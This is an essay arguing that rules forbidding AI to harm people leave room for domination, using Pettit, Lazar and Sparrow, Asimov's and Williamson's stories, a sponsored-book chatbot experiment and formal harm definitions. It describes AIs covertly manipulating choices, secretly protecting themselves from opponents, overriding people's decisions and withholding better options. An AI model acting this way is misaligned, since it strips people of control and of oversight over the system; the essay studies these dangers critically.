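# Why forbidding an AI to harm does not forbid it to dominate

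## What a rule against harm covers, and what power is

Many of the rules that novelists, lawmakers and technology companies have written for artificial intelligence tell it not to harm people, which means not injuring them or leaving them worse off. Such a rule limits what an AI may do to people, but it may not limit the power an AI holds over them. Political philosophers use the word "domination" for being subject to another's power to interfere in one's choices without controlling that power, whether or not the other ever uses it.

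An experiment on choosing books shows the gap between what a rule against harm covers and what power is. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers browse a real Kindle catalogue and pick one title to receive. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. When readers used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% picked one, about what chance would give. When they talked to a chatbot instructed to steer them towards sponsored titles, 61.2% did. The five leading language models used to run the chatbot did not differ significantly in their effect. Fewer than a quarter of the readers the chatbot steered reported noticing any bias.

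Nobody got hurt, and it is hard to find anyone who ended up worse off. The researchers offered every reader a dollar in place of the book, and those the chatbot had steered kept their books about as often as the others. This is a rough gauge, because most people in every group took the dollar. When the researchers then revealed which titles were sponsored and repeated the offer, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points among the steered readers, so a few of them did mind. Most of those who had kept their books still kept them. Yet about one in three of the readers had picked a different title because of an instruction they never saw.

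### Three strengths of harm rule

What a rule against harm covers depends on what its author means by harm. On the narrowest reading, harm means violence, so the rule forbids an AI to strike, shoot or poison anyone. It still allows the AI to refuse a person a loan or empty their bank account.

A stronger rule, the no-worse-off rule, forbids an AI to leave anyone worse off in money, health or anything else that makes a life go well. Whether someone is worse off depends on the baseline, which is the situation the outcome is compared with. Among the book buyers, a steered reader is one free book better off than if they had met no chatbot and received nothing, but an honest chatbot might have led them to a book that suited them better. Researchers have written several formulas for harm that set the baseline differently.

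The strongest version is a no-setback rule, which forbids an AI to set back any interest a person has. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg held that a person suffers harm, in the usual legal sense, only when someone invades one of their interests. He called interests in the things a person cannot do without, whatever their further goals, "welfare interests". The interest in running one's own life may be one of them. Richard Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* discusses Feinberg's view that everyone has a right of personal sovereignty, under which the person whose life it is "must be the one to decide—for better or worse" in private matters. Feinberg used this right to argue against laws that protect people from themselves. Under a no-setback rule, it also counts among the interests that an AI may not set back, so a reader whom an AI steers toward a book has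 a complaint even if the book turns out to be wonderful.

Under the harm principle, a state may restrict people's conduct only to prevent harm to others. Philosophers who defend the principle have reason to resist such a wide reading of "harm", because almost anything one person does affects somebody badly. Stephen McLeod describes this as a scope problem, since the principle stops protecting basic liberties such as free speech unless it distinguishes harming people from merely affecting them for the worse. A rule that forbids AI to set back people's interests has the same weakness, because what it forbids depends on which interests are counted.

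### Four accounts of power

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl started from the intuition that one party has power over another insofar as it can get the other to do something it would not otherwise do. A policeman who turns traffic left at a junction where most cars go straight on has power over the drivers. A bystander who "commands" drivers to keep to the right on an American road has none, because they would have done so anyway.

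Dahl turned this into a measure. Let *w* be something A does and *x* something B might do in response. The amount of A's power is

M = P(x | w) − P(x | not w),

the probability that B does *x* if A does *w*, less the probability that B does *x* if A does not. Dahl's example is a student, Jones, who has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him unless he reads it, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, and M is 0.98. The readers in the e-book experiment fit the formula too. When the chatbot merely placed sponsored titles first and described them neutrally, 26.8% of readers chose one, so the instruction to persuade has an M of about 0.34. Nothing in the formula mentions injury or threats. It does not require that A meant to have the effect, either.

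Dahl's measure needs an observable response from B. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, studied matters that never come to a decision. They used "nondecision-making" to mean confining decisions to issues that are safe for those in charge. Their example comes from a study of a small town given the pseudonym Springdale. Its school administrators had real grievances, but the town settled everything by unanimous vote, and people from outside the professions held most of the leading posts. The administrators kept quiet, so nobody had to vote them down. Bachrach and Baratz would not have called all of this "power", a word they reserved for compliance out of fear of a penalty. That definition is narrower than Dahl's, and too narrow to cover the book buyers, because nobody threatened them.

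The Springdale administrators knew what they wanted, but Steven Lukes argued that the deepest form of power works earlier, on people's perceptions and preferences. *The Age of Pre-emptive Power* (Tumin and Edelmann, 2025) takes this idea as a starting point for its account of AI. If the powerful can shape what others want, no grievance arises and there is nothing to keep off the agenda. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) offers a fitting example, a worker who accepts any meaningless job available because his self-respect depends on not being a "slacker". People have long disputed who is entitled to say that such a worker's real interests lie elsewhere.

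On these three accounts, power shows in what people do, say or want. The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, looks instead at what someone is in a position to do. Suppose every door in front of a person is open, but a doorkeeper could shut any of them at will. The person can walk through any door, but only because the doorkeeper lets them. On Pettit's view, the doorkeeper dominates the person even if he never shuts a door, and however kind he is.

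Gädeke, in *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2019), quotes Pettit's original three-part definition of domination as a capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other person is in a position to make. Pettit now prefers "uncontrolled" to "arbitrary". The change matters for AI because "arbitrary" suggests a lack of good reasons, and a system might have good reasons for everything it does while the people under it have no control over it.

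Pettit also defines interference broadly. A interferes with B's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a more burdensome one, or misrepresenting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of B's bicycle, which A can wreck, or damage by slashing a tyre so that B has to repair it before riding. A can also tell a credulous B that only idiots ride bicycles. Offering a reward that B is free to refuse is not interference, because it adds an option and leaves the existing ones unchanged.

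All four accounts are about power over people, as distinct from the power to achieve things, which the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, treats mainly as a question of fair distribution. An image generator gives someone who cannot draw the power to make a picture, but that alone gives no one power over anyone else. Even power over people need not take anything away from them. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players have agreed to this, and the coach uses the position to improve their play, so it would be strange to say that the coach disempowers them.

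### Coercion, persuasion and soft control

Coercion is getting someone to act by force or by threat of a penalty. Bachrach and Baratz distinguish the two. The victim of a threat still makes a choice, though a miserable one, so a robber who gets a wallet by threatening its owner has won compliance. If the robber has to kill the owner to get it, he has failed to win compliance.

Persuasion is changing someone's mind by giving reasons that the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation works by deceiving people or by bypassing or impairing their judgment. Bachrach and Baratz distinguish manipulation by its disguise. A manipulator hides what he is asking for and where the request comes from, and if he succeeds, the other person doesn't know that anyone asked for anything. The book chatbot is a mixed case by that test. It may have given readers good reasons to like a novel, which they could weigh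 for themselves, without saying why it had picked that novel to praise. Salvi and colleagues call the whole effect persuasion, but much of it would count as manipulation in the sense just given.

Soft control is power over people's choices exercised without force or threats. Its forms include persuasion, manipulation, agenda control, framing and preference shaping. Agenda control is power over which options or issues people consider, and in what order. An assistant has it when it decides which ten titles out of thousands a reader sees. Framing is presenting the same matter so that some considerations stand out over others, as when the assistant calls a long novel "immersive" rather than "slow". Preference shaping is changing what people want, rather than what they can get. An assistant does this if a year of its recommendations leaves a reader with a taste only for thrillers.

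On a first reading, the three strengths of harm rule treat these methods as follows.

| | No-violence rule | No-worse-off rule | No-setback rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Forbids force and threats of force, but not the threat of a locked account | Forbids it if the penalty, or the price of complying, leaves the person worse off | Forbids it |
| Persuasion | Permits it | Permits it, unless the person loses by following the advice | Appears to permit it, since the person still decides |
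| Manipulation | Permits it | Forbids it only if the person loses by it | Forbids it |
| Agenda control | Permits it | Forbids it only if the missing option was better and the baseline includes it | Appears to forbid it where the person has no say in what drops out |
| Framing | Permits it | Forbids it only if the person chooses worse because of it | Unclear, since every description frames its subject somehow |
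| Preference shaping | Permits it | Unclear: better off by the old wants or the new ones? | Appears to forbid it unless the person sought the change |

The no-worse-off rule is about results, so an AI could trick a man into a sound pension plan without breaking it. The no-setback rule would forbid the trick, but only because someone has added running one's own life to the list of interests.

### How an AI comes to have power over people

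Lazar calls automated systems "automatic authorities" when people use them to exercise power over others by determining what those others may know and have, and what their options will be. He distinguishes three ways of exercising power through such systems.

One way to exercise power is to act directly on people's interests. A state may use software to help decide who gets housing or a visa, or who stays in jail before trial. Harm rules fit this way of exercising power best, because there is usually an identifiable person who gained or lost something.

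Others shape people's options. Lazar's examples include software that makes an unwanted act impossible, where a law would have punished it. Meta put a four-foot boundary around users' avatars in its virtual world so that nobody could invade another user's personal space. Few would object to that restriction, but the users did not make it, and the same technique could block anything else. Tumin and Edelmann find a less visible form, similar to the power Bachrach and Baratz described, in the dashboards and queues of ordinary institutions, where software determines which patients look high-risk to a doctor and which cases reach the top of an investigator's pile.

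The remaining way to exercise power, according to Lazar, is to shape people's beliefs and desires, which is the kind of power Lukes describes. Search engines and recommendation feeds already do this. Lazar expects AI assistants to do it more, since they select and summarise information that people used to look up for themselves. He also counts honest persuasion as power, so a woman who changes a man's mind by showing him good evidence has exercised power over him. Calling something power therefore doesn't imply that it is wrong. But Lazar thinks power over others always needs justifying, even when it serves good ends, and that the justification must cover who exercises it and how, as well as for what purpose.

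Lazar measures power by its degree, by the range of a person's choices it affects, and by how many people are subject to the same holder. A system that nudges each voter by a fraction of a per cent has almost no power over any one of them but might still swing a close election.

It also matters whose power it is. Lazar says that if the people who built or deployed a system effectively control it, the power is theirs and the system is their tool. But a system very likely has power itself if it can substantially affect someone, could have acted otherwise, and is under no other agent's effective control. He thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are fairly clear examples. The book chatbot looks more like a tool, at least with respect to the sponsored titles.

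For any such case, one can ask who gained power, whether anyone was harmed, and what wording of a rule would have covered it. In the e-book experiment, the researchers, standing in for a seller, gained power because they wrote the chatbot's instructions. If there was harm, it was slight. A no-violence rule doesn't cover the case, and a no-worse-off rule probably doesn't either. Salvi and colleagues also ran a version that would have satisfied two rules that seem more promising, a ban on manipulation and a duty to disclose. They warned readers that the chatbot would promote certain books and labelled each one "Sponsored". Of those readers, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, a drop too small to be statistically significant. A rule that forbade shopping assistants to argue for a product on a seller's behalf would have covered every version in which the chatbot argued at all, but it would also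 have banned machines from doing most of what a good shop assistant does.

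## Kind rulers that never harm

Science-fiction writers asked what would happen if a machine perfectly obeyed a rule against harm, decades before anyone could build such a machine. Two of their stories are good thought experiments because the machines in them are competent, mean well and follow their rule.

### The Machines and the economy

In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), four computers called the Machines plan the world economy. War, famine and unemployment have ended. The Machines cannot force anyone to obey. They answer questions about what to make and where, and people act on the answers because the answers have proved good.

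Then small things start to go wrong. World Steel produces too much, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule, and output drops at a mercury mine in Spain. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, notices that several of the people involved belong to the Society for Humanity, which wants to be rid of the Machines. He concludes that they have been ignoring the Machines' advice in order to discredit it. He plans to outlaw the Society and bar anyone who won't sign an oath against it from every executive and technical post.

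Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, thinks Byerley has it backwards. The Machines know how far each executive tends to stray from their advice, and they slant the next answer so that straying produces the right result. She concludes that the errors must be deliberate. Every robot in Asimov's stories obeys a First Law, which forbids it to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. Calvin reasons that the Machines, which work for everybody, apply this law to humanity as a whole. In her view, economic disruption harms humanity most, and its most likely cause is the loss of the Machines. They must therefore protect themselves, which they do by easing their opponents out of positions of influence. They must also keep this secret, because people would be unhappy to learn that they no longer run their own affairs, and unhappiness is a harm too. A Machine had replied,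 "The matter admits of no explanation," when Byerley gave it the steel figures and asked what had gone wrong.

The opponents suffer little, and Byerley's proposed oath would have hurt far more people. Rama Vrasayana loses his iodine plant to a more efficient competitor and takes a job there with less responsibility and pay. Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge of the canal, is blamed for a cave-in that killed nobody, and resigns when his employers offer him a lower post.

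The First Law's ban on injury permits this steering, since nobody gets hurt when a Machine recommends one factory site over another. Its ban on inaction requires the steering, because a Machine that foresees a slump and could prevent it with a slanted answer breaks the law by giving a straight one. The change from "a human being" to "humanity" removes Vrasayana's protection. A rule against leaving any individual worse off would have forbidden what the Machine did to him, but it would have left the Machines' control over everyone else intact. A ban on slanted answers would have stopped much more, since advice is the only tool the Machines have.

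Byerley is appalled that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of the climate, war and economic forces that it did not understand. She has a point about how little people controlled before. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who write about domination do not think that bad weather literally dominates anyone, though they disagree about markets. In the story, planners that have aims and act on them have replaced forces that had none, which leaves people safer than they were but more subject to another's will.

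### The humanoids and the door knobs

Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" appeared three years earlier, in the July 1947 issue of Astounding Science Fiction. Underhill, who sells clumsy household androids in a small town, finds that a rival has opened nearby. The rival's products are small black humanoids, all controlled by a single brain on a distant planet. Their motto, which they call the Prime Directive, is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". One of them assures Underhill that they cannot injure anybody "unless to prevent greater injury to another".

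The humanoids are always polite. They ask Underhill to sign over his property in exchange for their service, and he refuses. One of his salesmen quits because a humanoid has told him he no longer needs to work. A trucking company signs itself over. Underhill's wife, Aurora, accepts a free trial of a humanoid that will leave only if she asks it to. The bank, now staffed by humanoids, files for his bankruptcy, and he is evicted within days because the judges and lawyers all have humanoid assistants. A ban on injury permits all of these steps, and a ruthless company with enough money could lawfully have taken most of them.

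When Underhill, upset, drives through a red light, the humanoid that stops him explains that driving is too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. The rule requires this control, because a humanoid that can drive more safely than Underhill fails to guard him from harm if it lets him drive. Nearly everything people do carries some risk, so the duty has no natural limit.

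The duty to guard does not explain everything the humanoids do. When Underhill asks for door knobs so that he can get into his own bathroom without help, a humanoid tells him that people have no need to open doors because its service includes every task. This makes nobody safer. The humanoid is acting on the word "serve", and it would take over the doors even if the motto left out "guard". Ranking "obey" above both would have let Underhill keep his car and his door knobs, but it would also have let the worst person in town give the humanoids orders.

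The humanoids perform brain surgery on people who remain unhappy. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, an essay on the two stories, says the operation removes the impulse to rebel and the memory of having rebelled. The humanoids' inventor, who tried to destroy them, says after his operation that he is happy. The patient will not complain, and a rule against injury prevents the surgery only if whoever applies the rule counts it as an injury.

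### The kind master

Roman writers discussed a small-scale ruler of this kind, the slave-owner who treats his slaves well. Pettit uses this example to argue for the account of freedom behind his definition of domination. The argument has four premises.

1. People choose freely only if they can choose as they wish, whatever anyone else would prefer them to do.
2. A master can interfere at will in what his slave chooses.
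3. A kind master does not interfere, so his slave can often do as he wishes, but only because the master is willing.
4. Kindness makes interference less likely without taking away the power to interfere.

Pettit concludes that the kind master's slave is not free. He thinks the same of a worker whose employer can fire her at will, and of a wife whose husband has legal powers that she lacks, even if the husband wishes he did not have them.

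The argument depends mostly on its first premise. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that a choice is free as long as nobody closes off any of the options, and anyone who agrees with him can reject that premise. But Berlin also pointed out that prisoners do not become free by learning to like prison. By similar reasoning, a wife should not become free by charming her husband into leaving her alone, as she would if only actual interference counted.

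In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if computers ever took control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it and, with luck, might become their pets. Many of those who took the danger seriously looked for ways to build a friendly superintelligence, meaning a friendly machine far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that success would not solve the problem. He adopts his opponents' assumption that a superintelligence could outwit any human attempt to limit its power. Only its own wish not to hurt people would then protect them, and they would be in the same position as a slave with a kind master.

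Sparrow considers the reply that a friendly AI could ask people what they want and then do it, leaving them to make the laws. He grants that this has some merit, but argues that freedom requires more than being listened to. Citizens can, as a last resort, overthrow a government that listens to them and then does as it likes, but nobody could overthrow this AI. He expects people to start pandering to it, much as cats and dogs work to please whoever feeds them. He concludes that anyone who thinks AI research might lead to superintelligence should reconsider doing it.

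That conclusion depends heavily on the borrowed assumption. The argument covers only an AI that nobody can restrain, so it does not apply to one that people can switch off. But people may come to depend on such a system until switching it off is no longer a serious option.

### Gentle giants and unbreakable rules

If the capacity to interfere with someone is enough for domination, many harmless people dominate somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects examples from Pettit's critics: a gentle giant who could overpower his neighbours, a gifted talker who could charm the gullible out of their savings, and a caregiver who could throw a patient down the stairs. Pettit has accepted that even loving parents dominate their children where no law restrains them. The critics worry that if domination is this common, it is hardly worth complaining about.

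Marilyn Friedman's solution is to count only actual or attempted interference as domination, but this implies that a kind master does not dominate. It seems better to ask what someone can do without facing consequences. A caregiver who would go to prison for hurting a patient is strong enough to do it but cannot do it freely. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, also limits which choices matter. He thinks domination is clearly objectionable only when it threatens a person's basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and managing one's own affairs, and he allows that social disapproval can sometimes protect these well enough without a law. On these terms, a gentle giant who lives among neighbours, police and courts dominates nobody. The Machines and the humanoids still do, because no one is left who could impose consequences on them.

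Ian Shapiro's example of a playground bully is harder to deal with. The bully could beat up any of the smaller children, but everyone knows that he only beats up the black ones. It seems odd to say that he dominates the white children just as much. A reliably kind AI would have the same relation to everyone that the bully has to the white children. Pettit could answer by separating the worry that someone is likely to interfere from the worry that someone has the power to. Good character makes interference less likely but doesn't reduce the power to interfere. Pettit and his critics disagree about how much that power should trouble anyone once the likelihood of interference is close to zero.

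An AI that could not break its rule against harm might not dominate people. Sparrow thinks that an AI that never wants to harm people is still their master, because it could harm them if it wanted to. He accepts that people might stay free if its design made it unable to want to harm them. But he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he wonders whether a machine with that limit would count as an agent. Pettit likewise thinks that self-restraint reduces domination only if an inner block removes the agent's ability to act otherwise, as a deep-seated neurosis might.

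An unbreakable rule removes only the power to do what it forbids. Asimov's Machines steer humanity precisely because they cannot break the First Law. An AI that could never injure anyone might still remove people's options, make them harder to choose or misdescribe them, and each of these counts as interference under Pettit's definition.

Who can change the rule also matters. If a company can rewrite it without asking anybody, the company has power over everyone who relies on the AI, however well the AI behaves. Williamson's inventor saw that danger and built the humanoids so that no one could misuse them, but this also meant that no one, including him, could correct them.

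Publishing the rule and enforcing it reliably would help somewhat. The political theorist Frank Lovett once argued that public, reliably enforced rules can end domination even when the people living under them had no part in writing them. He accepted the awkward consequence that South African apartheid might have stopped being dominating, though it would still have been oppressive, if its officials had kept strictly to explicit rules. That is hard to believe because only one side wrote the rules.

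### Domination or inferiority

Sparrow's talk of pets mixes a complaint about power with a complaint about rank. A superintelligence could do what it liked with people, and they could not face it as equals. The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks rank is the real issue. In a 2023 book, which Pettit explains and answers at length, Kolodny argues that everyone has a claim against being set beneath another person in a social hierarchy. He thinks inferiority matters less if it is brief, limited to one setting or easy to escape, and that only natural persons can be superiors. On this view, it would be "a kind of category mistake" to rank a citizen below a collective body such as a state, so the citizen's complaint has to be about the officials who make the state's decisions.

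An AI is not a natural person, so by this reasoning it cannot be anybody's superior, although the people who control it can be. That fits many real systems, which some company runs for its own ends. It gives a strange result for Asimov's world, where no human controls the Machines and everyone is equally under them. Nobody there ranks below anybody else because of the Machines, so the complaint about inferiority does not apply. Kolodny does allow that subjection to an "alien power" may be objectionable in itself, but a critic of the Machines who relied on that would be making a complaint very close to Pettit's. Pettit's complaint requires only an agent, by which he means a system that can reliably pursue a goal as circumstances vary, guided by its representations of them, and the Machines easily meet that definition.

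Kolodny also objects that domination, as Pettit defines it, is inescapable. Any set of people might band together to interfere with someone, so everyone would always be under the power of some possible gang. Pettit replies that a gang that might form does not yet have power over anybody. Strangers who could conceivably gang up on a passer-by do not dominate him, but a café full of hostile racists does dominate the person they are hostile to if each of them knows that the others would back him up. The same distinction applies to AI. A company that can rewrite its model's rules today already has power over the model's users, while a thief who might steal the model next year is a risk, and how much to worry about him depends on how likely the theft is.

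Pettit's most telling example against Kolodny comes from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit argues that if the wrong done to Nora is inferiority, Torvald could put it right by being thoroughly well disposed towards her, or Nora could by being defiant, without any change in the law. Nora would then be partly to blame if she went on submitting. But if she is wronged by domination, the only remedy is to take away Torvald's power.

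This is a little unfair to Kolodny. In Pettit's own summary of him, feeling grateful to someone for not using his power is one way of submitting to it, so a grateful Nora would still be Torvald's inferior. But Pettit is right that a theory built on attitudes makes the remedy too easy. The maker of a very powerful AI could give it a modest manner and train its users not to feel grateful, without changing anything else.

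### Handing decisions to a better judge

None of this shows that people should always keep decisions for themselves. The humanoid that stops Underhill is right about his driving, since he has just gone through cross traffic without noticing. In Asimov's world, war and famine might return if humanity regained its say. Pettit does not claim that freedom from domination is the only thing worth having. Sparrow concedes that people might sometimes be right to agree to become an AI's pets, although he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular. A person who hands a decision to a better judge may also get more of what she wants, and getting what they want is a large part of why people care about choosing.

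People who hand decisions over to an AI could train it to accept human oversight. By Pettit's standards, this is a weaker safeguard than keeping the AI subject to democratic processes, because training restrains it from inside and a democratic process can check it from outside. Another safeguard would be to let AI complete tasks, such as driving a car, and forbid it to govern society. That works well for a single car, since the passenger picks the destination and can drive herself tomorrow. But in both stories the tasks add up to governing. Each question that people put to the Machines is a task, such as how much steel to make or where to build a plant. Driving Underhill home is also a task, and it remains one even when humanoids drive every car and nobody else may. A rule that allowed AI to do tasks but not to govern would need a way to tell when tasks had become governing. Whether people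 can still take the work back is a better sign of this than the size of each task.

### Keeping delegated power under control

Pettit's remedies are for the state, which has far more power than any citizen and which nobody can do without. *Domination and Subordination* asks that citizens together choose who governs, that anyone be able to challenge a decision in the courts, the media or the streets, and that a constitution stop the state from confining people or singling some of them out for mistreatment. It does not ask that each citizen control the state. The counterparts for an AI are that people can revoke its power, contest its decisions and turn to an alternative. Asimov and Williamson both show how such safeguards can exist on paper and still fail.

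A right to revoke an AI's authority is useful only if people can exercise it without unbearable hardship and without the AI's help. Aurora Underhill has the right to send her humanoid away. But by the time she might want to, it cooks, cleans, teaches her daughter music and is rebuilding the house, and the humanoids have put nearly everyone else she could have hired out of business. Calvin thinks nobody can stop the Machines any longer, because they would deal with anyone who tried as they have dealt with the Society's members.

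People can contest a decision only if they know the reasons for it and have a judge who does not depend on the system they are challenging. Villafranca protested that he had followed the Machine's instructions faithfully and that its answer had been different the first time. His employers settled the matter by putting his data through the Machine again. Underhill's case went before judges who had humanoid assistants.

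Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test" for whether safeguards of this kind are working. If the state decides to build a prison behind someone's house, she should have good reason to think that it was just tough luck, meaning that the system, working properly, would have reached the same decision without any hostility towards her. Vrasayana's case fails this test. His bankruptcy looked like tough luck, because a better plant had opened in the same city, but a regional official finds it surprising that the Machine never warned Vrasayana to modernise or merge, as it normally would have. If he had not belonged to the Society, he would presumably have been warned and kept his business.

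Alternatives matter because people who can easily leave a relationship are less dependent on it, as Lovett argued in his earlier work. Lincoln Ngoma, who runs the Tropic Region in Asimov's story, regards his Machine as a labour-saving device and is confident that his people could manage without it, though perhaps less well and more slowly. He may be right, but only if somebody has kept in practice. To be able to do without its planning AI, an economy would need human planners who make real decisions often enough to stay good at it. Some of those decisions would be worse than the AI's, so Ngoma's region would have to accept a few more canals finished late, even while the Machine was working perfectly.

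## An agent built to avoid harm

Asimov never said exactly what his robots should count as harm, and Calvin could explain the Machines' conduct only by supposing that they had broadened the word's meaning. An AI that has to calculate harm needs a more exact definition. Since 2022, computer scientists have written definitions precise enough to put into an AI's objective, so that an agent can subtract the harm it expects to do from the expected good. These definitions are the most exact form of the no-worse-off rule, but they still require a baseline for comparison.

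### Harm as a number

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a standard idea in philosophy, that an action harms someone who would have been better off without it. They replace "without it" with a comparison chosen in advance, which they call the default action. Harm is the amount by which the person would have been better off if the agent had taken the default action:

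h(a, x, y; M) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y; M) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

Here *a* is what the agent did, *x* is the circumstances it could not affect, and *y* is what happened. ā is the default action, and Y(ā) is the outcome it would have produced. Nobody can observe that outcome, so the formula averages over every possible outcome y′, weighting each by its probability given what did happen. U is how good an outcome is for the person, and M is a causal model, a set of equations describing how actions and circumstances produce outcomes. The "max" sets the harm to zero wherever the person would have done no better under the default.

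The agent then maximises V = U − λh, where λ is its harm aversion. If λ is zero, the agent will do one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. With a higher λ, it requires 1 + λ units of benefit for each unit of harm.

Their medical example is a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way 80% survive, so an agent that looks only at survival values the treatments equally, although doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1. The default is no treatment, and survival counts as 1 and death as 0. Nobody who dies after Treatment 1 would have lived without it, so its harm is 0. Half of the people whom Treatment 2 kills would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1. V is therefore 0.8 for Treatment 1 and 0.8 − 0.1λ for Treatment 2, so an agent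 with any harm aversion (λ > 0) prefers Treatment 1, as doctors do.

The penalty also works well for an assistant that manages money. Alice has put $80 into the stock market. Her assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20, make a trade that is certain to add $10, or cancel the investment. An assistant that maximises her average return multiplies the stake by 20, which turns a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. One that penalises uncertainty will shrink or even cancel her investment, but never makes the trade that adds $10. One that penalises harm, with Alice's own investment as the default, never lowers her expected return. That default protects Alice's plan from her assistant, but it would not protect her from an assistant that knew of a trade worth $50 and made the one worth $10.

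### A default level of wellbeing

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, compare the outcome with a default level of wellbeing, *d*, instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if the person ends up below *d* and the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. A diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters count on tips and so *d* is higher, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

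The same three researchers turned this into an amount in *Quantifying Harm* (2022), which they expanded in 2026:

harm = max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

In this formula, u(o) is how well off the person is and u(o′) is how well off they would have been under an alternative. If there are several alternatives, we use the one that gives the largest result. Taking the smaller of *d* and u(o′) means that failing to do the impossible doesn't count as harm. For example, if the customary tip is $20 and a diner is carrying only $5, she does the waiter no harm by leaving $5.

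For the two treatments, Beckers and colleagues set *d* at "cured" and compare each treatment with both the other and no treatment. Treatment 1 then harms 16% of patients, because 20% die after it and Treatment 2 would have saved four-fifths of them. Treatment 2 harms all of the 20% it kills, including those the disease would have killed anyway. They object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody.

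That is a good objection to one default, but Richens and colleagues can choose another. When a doctor breaks clinical guidelines by leaving a patient untreated, they take the guideline treatment as the default, so the doctor's inaction counts as harm. A bystander who does nothing for the same patient does no harm, because nobody expected the bystander to act.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern also object to the rival definition. In their example, an officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. The rival definition allows a comparison with a case where the officer attempts the rescue and the second sharpshooter still doesn't fire, so the officer counts as having harmed a man he could not have saved. In the journal version of their paper (2024), they accept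 that people judge some cases with the same causal structure differently. They mention that a common remedy is to bring in norms about what people ought to do, but they don't pursue it.

Neither group has a general method for choosing the default, and both regard the freedom to choose it as a strength. This is reasonable, since a drug trial also has to specify what the drug is compared with. But in many of their examples, the default depends on what one person owes another. Someone who decides not to give a friend her golf clubs has not harmed him, but a shop clerk who withholds clubs that a customer has paid for has harmed the customer. A harm rule for an AI adviser therefore requires first deciding what an adviser owes the people it advises.

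More recent work has found another problem when there are more than two options. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) describe a hypothetical trial of treatments for latent tuberculosis.

- Without treatment, a sixth of patients die within a year and the rest stay as they are.
- On strong antibiotics, half are cured with some side-effects and half develop a highly drug-resistant form.
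- On weak antibiotics, a sixth are cured without side-effects and the rest develop a less resistant form.

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment. An agent that made each new treatment the baseline for the next could approve the switch to strong antibiotics and then the switch to weak ones, leaving most patients worse off than with no treatment.

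The circle arises from counting how many people lose, but not how much, and from moving the baseline. The formula of Richens and colleagues avoids it as long as the default stays fixed, because every option then gets a single score. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average wellbeing, which cannot produce a circle either. But average wellbeing is the same for Treatments 1 and 2, so comparing it loses the distinction that the harm formula was meant to capture.

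### Three plans for a town

Suppose a town's present situation is worth 5 to it, and an AI planner has found three plans, worth 10, 8 and 6. The planner shows the council only the plan worth 6, and the council accepts it because it is an improvement. Richens and colleagues' formula gives a different amount of harm for each default.

| Default | What the town would have had | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser, and the town stays as it is | 5 | 0 |
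| No adviser, but one chance in four that the council finds the best plan itself | 10 or 5 | 1 on average |
| The planner shows one plan at random | 10, 8 or 6 | 2 on average |
| The planner shows all three, and the council picks the best | 10 | 4 |

Against no adviser, the town has gained 1. Against full disclosure, it has lost 4. Nothing about the planner's conduct differs between the rows.

Beckers and colleagues' formula gives the same range of harm, from 0 if *d* is 5 to 4 if *d* is 10. The result also depends on which alternatives the model contains. Suppose the developer's model allows the planner only two actions, showing the plan worth 6 and showing nothing. Harm is then zero even if *d* is 10, because the only alternative to showing the plan leaves the town at 5.

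Beckers and colleagues describe a dispute of this kind over a self-driving car that injures its driver, Bob, by hitting a safety fence to avoid a stationary car. The manufacturer's model includes two options, hitting the fence or doing nothing. Doing nothing would have injured Bob more severely. Bob adds a third option, alerting him, and says he would have steered clear. Under the stricter of their two definitions of harm, the car harmed Bob only if his option belongs in the model.

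Making an agent more averse to harm cannot make up for a bad baseline. Suppose the planner's developer earns 3 if the town adopts the plan worth 6, 1 if it adopts the plan worth 8 and nothing if it adopts the best plan, and the planner maximises these earnings minus λ times the harm. If harm is measured against having no adviser, all the penalties are zero, so the planner shows the plan worth 6 however large λ is. If harm is measured against full disclosure, the planner switches to the best plan once λ exceeds three-quarters. A planner that cared only about the town's welfare would show the best plan without any harm rule, so the rule matters for agents that also have other goals.

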